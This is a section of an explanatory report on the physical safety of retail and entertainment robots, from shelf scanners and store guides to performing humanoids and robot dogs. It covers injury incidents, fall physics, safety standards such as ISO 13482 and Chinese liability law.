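Tally was an established product when it gained the certificate, having been in shops for about ten years. But the 40 tests cover many different subjects and do not measure a miss rate. Neither announcement gives a stopping distance, the postures of the people the robot had to detect, or the number of repeats. A buyer could ask Simbe for the test report and check whether the tests included a crouching adult and a crawling child.

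A laboratory also tests a robot at only one point in its life. After three years of 12-hour days, a robot may have worn wheels, a scratched lens and a depth camera that a trolley has knocked out of alignment. Laboratories that OSHA recognises have to inspect factories to check that new units still match the approved design, but these inspections don't cover robots already in shops. The retailer or the maker has to check those, ideally with a short detection test each morning like the one California required of Monarch's tractors.

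Crowds, such as those on the Saturday before Christmas, may also surround a robot so closely that it can't move without breaking its distance rules. Standing still is then the safest option, but a stationary robot narrows the aisle and people may trip over its base. A retailer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the robot docked during the busiest hours.

A robot's software may change more often than any other part of it. LG advertises that its robots receive updates automatically. Such an update can fix a safety fault in every shop overnight, but it could equally introduce one. The maker has to decide which changes affect a safety function and therefore need another review by the laboratory.

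In January, Simbe (2026) announced Tally 4.0, which has new cameras and computing hardware, for delivery from the middle of the year. The company's design chief called it "faster", which could mean that it processes data faster or moves faster. The March certification announcements do not specify a version, so retailers receiving a Tally 4.0 should check that the certificate covers it.

### Injuries, and who would know about them

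No injury or lawsuit involving Tally, Marty or a robotic floor scrubber seems to have received wide publicity. That is mildly reassuring after years of use in many shops, and it is consistent with the robots' low speeds. But it doesn't show how often injuries happen, because a customer with a bruised ankle may complain only to the shop, and a retailer can settle a more serious claim privately.

The best-known cases involve other kinds of robots. Farber (2016) describes a report that a 300-pound (136-kilogram) security robot at a Californian shopping centre knocked down and ran over a 16-month-old boy. His mother said it hit his head and kept moving. Toddlers are a difficult case for any robot in a public place, and the security robot was probably much heavier than a shelf scanner.

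KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which a Starship delivery robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University and struck her several times, according to the university police report. The public knows about the case because of the police report and the lawsuit that followed, neither of which would result from an ordinary bump in a supermarket.

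The most useful records are retailers' accident reports and insurance claims. Manufacturers have the robots' logs of stops and faults, and UL Solutions has the test results. Employers must record many injuries to their workers, but those records don't include injuries to customers.

These companies could settle much of the question quickly. Suppose each of Kroger's 500 robots passes close to 100 shoppers a day. That makes 50,000 encounters a day, or about 18 million a year. If no one were injured in a year, we could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in six million encounters causes an injury. But the calculation only works if shops record every injury, including those they consider the customer's fault.

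The same records would be even more valuable for floor scrubbers. Walmart kept its cleaning robots when it dropped Bossa Nova, and Tesco began introducing them in about 600 small British shops in June 2026. A scrubber is typically heavier than a shelf scanner and leaves the floor wet behind it, so a retailer should count slips there as well as collisions.

### Jobs and cameras

Workers and shoppers mostly complain about issues other than safety. Simbe claims that Tally can save employees up to 50 hours of work a week, and unions ask whose work it would replace. A branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers in the Pacific Northwest objected in July 2026 that its members regularly do this work. Kathy Finn, who leads the union's Local 770 in Los Angeles, wants employers to discuss such changes with staff before the robots arrive. Rachel Fournier, who works at a Ralphs, said that Tally "just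 showed up out of nowhere". The companies reply that the robots take over dull tasks and leave employees more time for customers.

Fournier also worries that managers could use the robots to watch employees. Some shoppers feel that the machines are following them, understandably, since a robot scanning a shelf moves slowly along the same route as a person browsing it. Simbe says that Tally is not designed to identify or track people, and Stop & Shop says that Marty can't record video. But Marty sends still pictures to remote workers, and Tally 4.0 takes panoramic images of the shop. People will sometimes be in these pictures, so customers and employees need to know how long the companies keep them and who can look at them.

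As evidence that shoppers accept its robots, Simbe reports that 99% are "as or more likely" to return after seeing one. That figure includes shoppers who are indifferent to the robots. Jennifer Boulanger, a Los Angeles shopper who objects to them, plans to go to Trader Joe's more often.

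## Robots that guide, greet and perform for customers

A robot that guides, greets or entertains customers has to approach or attract them, so keeping its distance can't be its main safety measure, whereas a shelf-scanning robot can treat shoppers as obstacles and wait for them to move. One of the most detailed records of customer-facing robots in daily use is old and comes from German home-improvement stores.

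### Nine guides in three stores

*TOOMAS* (Gross, Boehme and colleagues, 2009) describes a robot that led customers to the product they wanted. It was 1.5 metres tall, weighed 75 kilograms and guided people at up to 1 metre per second, which gave it a quarter of the raspberry robot's kinetic energy. It patrolled the store until its sensors detected someone standing still or facing it, then offered help. In 90% of encounters, people waited for the robot to speak first. Customers searched up to 60,000 products on a touch screen because the stores were too noisy for speech recognition. The robot then drove ahead, matched its speed to the customer's and moved aside at the shelf.

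TÜV, a German inspection body, required the team to add a laser scanner 35 centimetres above the floor, which they hadn't planned to use. TÜV approved the robot after a series of safety tests.

Between April 2008 and February 2009, nine of the robots drove 2,187 kilometres and, by the team's count, guided more than 8,600 customers to their products. The team seems to have counted tours rather than people, since the average customer started about one and a half tours. The table covers the last four months of this period.

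| Store | Tours started | Reached the product | Customer pressed stop | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,924 | 2,775 (40%) | 2,298 (33%) | 1,851 (27%) |
| 2 | 1,996 | 899 (45%) | 648 (32%) | 449 (22%) |
| 3 | 5,768 | 2,143 (37%) | 2,060 (36%) | 1,565 (27%) |

Customers who pressed stop may have found something similar on the way, so the last column is a better measure of the robot's performance. Excluding stopped tours, the robots reached the product 60% of the time, compared with 84% in the first five months, when three robots worked in one store. Different counting may explain part of the drop. When a customer wandered off, the team at first attributed the end of the tour to the customer, but it later listed uncooperative customers among the causes of failure.

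The other main cause was crowds. Groups of people blocked the aisles, and when an aisle was packed, the robot could not work out its position from its sensor readings. At the busiest times, staff sometimes had to take the robots off the floor, although that is probably when customers have the most trouble finding a free employee.

Engineers came about one day a week to adjust the software. Otherwise the robots needed staff mainly to switch them on and off, far less help than the crop robots needed. But Gross and colleagues counted failed tours, not bumps or near misses.

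About 88% of the customers who answered a question at the end of a tour were satisfied, but those whose tour had failed never reached the question. *Robot-Assisted Article Search in Do-It-Yourself-Stores* (Poeschl, 2011) describes a fairer test, which compared shopping with and without the robot and had 94 participants. The robot was easy to use but had no advantage over shopping without it. Walmart later reached a similar conclusion about its shelf scanners.

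Fraunhofer IPA's *Care-O-bot® 4 celebrates its première as shopping assistant* (2016) describes Paul, a robot that greeted customers in an electronics store in Ingolstadt and accompanied them to the right department.

### Children who block and hit robots

Some customers teased TOOMAS. When the team tried tracking people with radio tags, many customers left the tags among the shelves to mislead the robot. Children in a Japanese shopping mall insulted a social robot (one designed to interact with people), repeatedly blocked its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously mistreated the robot, and most had done so because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed mistreating it. The interviews covered only children who had misbehaved, so they can't show how common such behaviour was.

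A protective stop does nothing to discourage a child who blocks the robot on purpose. The robot reacts every time the child steps in front of it, and a few children can hold it in place for as long as they like. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* proposes software that predicts when abuse is likely and moves the robot away before the abuse starts.

The prediction has to come early, because a robot that drives off when children are already around it may hit one of them. The strawberry robot's rule, which forbids any movement within 1.2 metres of a person, would protect the children by keeping the robot still, but the robot could not then get away from them.

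### What is in shops now

Customer-facing robots in ordinary shops are still mostly at the trial stage. *Field Trial of an Autonomous Shopworker Robot* (2024) describes a robot in a hat shop that encouraged customers to try on hats, partly through social pressure. The robot needed around 150,000 lines of code for this one job. *Customer-Facing Social Robots in the Grocery Store*, a Finnish field trial, identifies seven possible roles, including guide and sales promoter, but it surveyed only 39 customers.

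In China, the robots that shoppers meet are often performers. Shopping centres, parks and museums put on shows in which humanoids dance or do martial arts, and some let visitors play with robot dogs. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) cites an estimate that the country's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. One leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan (about $15,000) in 2025, and some newer robots cost less than a tenth of that. An amusement park manager told the magazine that anyone who could afford a robot could go into the business, because the remote control is very easy for a beginner to learn.

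Humanoids that do a shop assistant's work are less advanced. 新华网's *从训练场走进市民生活 成都人工智能产业观察* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, shows engineers in Chengdu collecting training data by guiding robots as they pick up bottles and put them on shelves in a full-size mock shop. In 高 (2026), *机器人会上“秀”绝活*, Fang Rui, who runs a humanoid training site in the same province, says many robots succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed scene, but far less often if the objects or surroundings change slightly. A dance routine on a clear floor avoids that problem, although spectators can still move.

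### A toddler at Stanford

The security robot that knocked down the 16-month-old boy mentioned earlier was a K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. In July 2016 it was patrolling Stanford Shopping Center autonomously, with no barrier between it and the shoppers. According to the company's account, reproduced in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016), the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him, but he then ran backwards into its front and fell. The company said the robot stopped and drove on only after his guardians had fetched him. His mother said that it didn't stop. According to her account in Farber, it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

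Knightscope also said that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration and its motors had not reacted as they would to an obstacle. The company may have meant this as evidence that the robot hadn't driven over anything. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) interpreted it as an admission that the sensors had failed. Both interpretations fit the data, because a 136-kilogram robot might not register a toddler's foot.

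At its usual speed of about 1 mile per hour, the K5 has only 14 joules of kinetic energy, less than a tenth of the raspberry robot's, but its weight could still injure someone already on the floor.

The company also said its robots had run for more than 35,000 hours without a reported incident. Even if no one had been injured in that time, this would rule out only injury rates above about one per 11,700 hours. The parents said a security guard told them the same robot had hurt another child days earlier, but this remains unconfirmed. The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016) quotes the centre as saying it had docked the robots until it finished investigating.

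### Chengdu and Wuhan

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall was walking and turning in front of a crowd at a shopping centre in Chengdu, with no barrier between them. After about ten minutes, it left its planned path and moved towards the spectators, according to 星岛头条's *机械人成都商场表演酿意外 与老人相碰双双倒地* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. An older man at the front backed away, but the people behind him left him no room, and he and the robot collided and fell. He had soft-tissue injuries and left hospital the next day.

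The business running the show said the robot's program had no fault, but it was withdrawing the robot for inspection. 방 notes in the Korean newspaper article *'넘어지고 부딪히고' 中휴머노이드 로봇, 시연 무대서 '망신살'* that the maker's identity was not public. It is also unclear whether somebody was steering the robot or it was playing back a fixed routine. In a fixed routine, a small slip of the feet could send a robot off course without any fault in the program.

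On 7 June 2026, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl in the face outside a robot shop in Wuhan, leaving a deep cut in her forehead. 大象新闻's *女童好奇和机器狗互动被猛撞受伤 安全措施缺失引争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a parent's post about the accident. The girl had crouched to play with the dog when a boy of seven or eight worked the remote control, and the dog suddenly charged into her. The parent wrote that there were no warning signs and that staff had warned nobody.

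An employee confirmed the collision but didn't know how it had happened, and said that staff supervise any child who uses the controls. The police were still handling the case. The shop planned to add a fence.

If the parent is right, the dog followed a command to drive into someone and may have worked as its maker intended. Either it had no safety function that could override such a command, or that function failed. A person detector does little to prevent collisions if the remote control can override it.

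Other accidents in China also happened during performances. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) describes one at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, when an employee with a remote control misjudged the distance. 世界新聞網's *女童看表演遭宇樹機器人踢斷牙、臉留疤 談了9個月終和解* (2026), from the Chinese-language World Journal, adds that the robot was a Unitree humanoid in a rehearsal and that the family settled after more than nine months. In June 2026, another humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, where there was again no barrier.

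A barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented most of these injuries. Some operators already use one, but 中国新闻周刊 found no common rule on how far away spectators should stand or whether operators need a licence. The park manager it interviewed has four trained operators, posts a second employee at every show to watch the crowd, and clears people away before any large movement. These precautions are sensible but voluntary. Keeping spectators at a distance also prevents contact that customers enjoy, such as a child patting a robot dog.

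### When stopping means falling

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when it cuts its power and applies its brakes, but a humanoid falls when it loses power because its motors must keep correcting its balance.

Suppose that a humanoid is 1.6 metres tall, weighs 50 kilograms, has its mass spread evenly from head to foot, and topples stiffly when the power fails. Its centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, so the fall releases

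mgh = 50 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 390 joules.

Walking at one metre per second, the same robot has 25 joules of kinetic energy. A stop of this kind therefore releases about 16 times as much energy as the movement it was meant to stop. The robot's head reaches the floor at

√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9 metres per second.

A fall that starts from a one-degree lean takes about 1.7 seconds. An adult who is paying attention can get out of the way in that time if there is room, which the man in Chengdu did not have. A real robot might fold at the knees and hips and land closer to its feet.

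The barrier should also be far enough away to allow for a fall. If the robot needs one metre to stop walking and can then topple forwards, spectators should stand at least 2.6 metres away, and further if the show includes kicks.

A better protective stop would keep the robot balancing on the spot, or make it sit down before the power goes off. Both need working power, sensors and software, so balance control becomes a safety function. A fault that halted the machine was only a nuisance on the kiwifruit robot, but on a humanoid it can make the robot fall on someone.

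Suppose a humanoid's main computer crashes once every 1,000 hours, and the robot falls each time. That crash rate might be tolerable on a slow wheeled robot, but the humanoid would fall 1,000 times in a million hours, whereas performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in that time. Many of the falls would happen with nobody in reach, but the gap would still be very large. One way to narrow it would be to add a second controller, with its own battery, that only has to lower the robot to the floor.

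An emergency stop button that only cuts the power has the same drawback. Someone who presses it because the robot is leaning over a child may make things worse.

Humanoids also fall with the power on. Three days before the Chengdu accident, a humanoid called IRON, from the carmaker Xpeng, lost its balance in front of hundreds of people in Shenzhen. It couldn't get up, and staff carried it away. Xpeng replied that IRON had walked successfully several times and fallen only once, but that is a high rate of falls for a machine meant to work near people.

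A robot dog falls a shorter distance. If it weighs 15 kilograms and its body drops 30 centimetres, the fall releases about 44 joules. Its folding legs could still trap a child's fingers.

### Two standards for robots that may fall

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside industry. The edition ISO listed as current in June 2026, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), concentrates on mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A humanoid that dances for customers in a shop fits none of these types well.

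BSI's *Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body, explains that the standard needed revising because makers had little experience of service robots in real use in 2014. As a result, its requirements did not distinguish enough between types of robot. They also did not fully reflect which parts makers could buy.

The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, explicitly includes commercial robots. In June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting approval. A webinar by the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may already be published or close to publication. The webinar also covers UL 3300, the standard to which Tally is certified.

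An earlier ISO draft, from 2024, already covered several of the problems in these accidents, with clauses on power failure, stability control, instability in a collision and protection against unauthorised use. The last of these would be relevant to the Wuhan case if the boy took the remote without permission. The draft also had a mandatory annex on how reliably safety functions must perform, and another that relates the standard to the EU's new Machinery Regulation.

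A separate project, ISO 25785-1, deals mainly with balance. ISO justified the project by saying that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, that the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

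The draft was at the committee stage in June 2026, with wider votes still to come. Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

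Even then, the standard won't apply in shops. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The Chengdu humanoid and the Wuhan dog would both fall outside it because of where they were used, and the dog would also be excluded if a boy was driving it. For robots used elsewhere, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482. Makers of shop robots could still use the first standard's engineering solutions, such as a safe way for a robot to sit down, which works as well in a shopping centre as in a warehouse.

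### Who pays for an injury

Neither standard specifies who pays when a robot hurts someone. A Chinese court had to decide this after a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked down a running child under four in March 2024 and cut the child's brow. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (人民日报 [People's Daily], 2026) describes the case.

The restaurant paid some of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal, but the family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). They argued that there were no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian had also been careless. It held the restaurant responsible for half of the loss.

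The court weighed the restaurant's conduct against the guardian's. It apparently didn't need to establish whether the robot had missed the child, detected the child too late or been unable to brake in time. A family can recover some money this way without understanding the robot, but the maker learns little about what to fix. Paying half of 10,000 yuan also gives a restaurant little incentive to change much, although the judge recommended warning signs, better routes, regular maintenance and staff training.

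China's Civil Code provides three routes to compensation that matter here.

| Cause of the injury | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| A defective product | The maker or the seller; the injured person may claim from either |
| A venue's failure to keep people safe | The business that runs the venue |
| Another person's act | That person; the venue has supplementary liability if it also failed in its duty |

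The Wuhan accident could involve all three. The boy may have driven the dog at the girl, the shop may have supervised him badly, and the dog may have lacked a safety function it should have had.

The causes of an accident can be hard to separate. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot drove into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers blamed an employee who had pressed forward instead of back. The maker said the robot's quality was not at fault and explained that its open face cover had switched off the obstacle sensors. But a designer could have prevented the robot from driving with its sensors off, so a court could reasonably have blamed the design as well.

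In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on disputes involving AI. Article 9 confirms that makers and sellers bear product liability when a defective AI product causes harm. This mostly applies the existing rule to AI, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody is responsible for what the software did.

Article 17 may help injured people more. A bystander can film an accident, but the company usually holds the logs that would explain it. A party who can't obtain evidence for objective reasons may ask the court to collect it, and the court may also do so on its own initiative where necessary. The family in Wuhan could ask the court to collect the robot dog's command log, which might show whether anyone was driving it.

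Zheng Fei, a law professor in Beijing, would consider adjusting the burden of proof in highly technical cases where companies hold most of the evidence. Another law professor, Zhang Li, wants humanoid robots in public places to undergo a safety assessment and their operators to report accidents.

A court can collect only the data that a robot has stored. Since May 2026, the city of Hangzhou has encouraged companies to give each robot a code and record its manufacture, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records could help trace a badly repaired robot, but they wouldn't show what the robot detected in the second before it hit someone.
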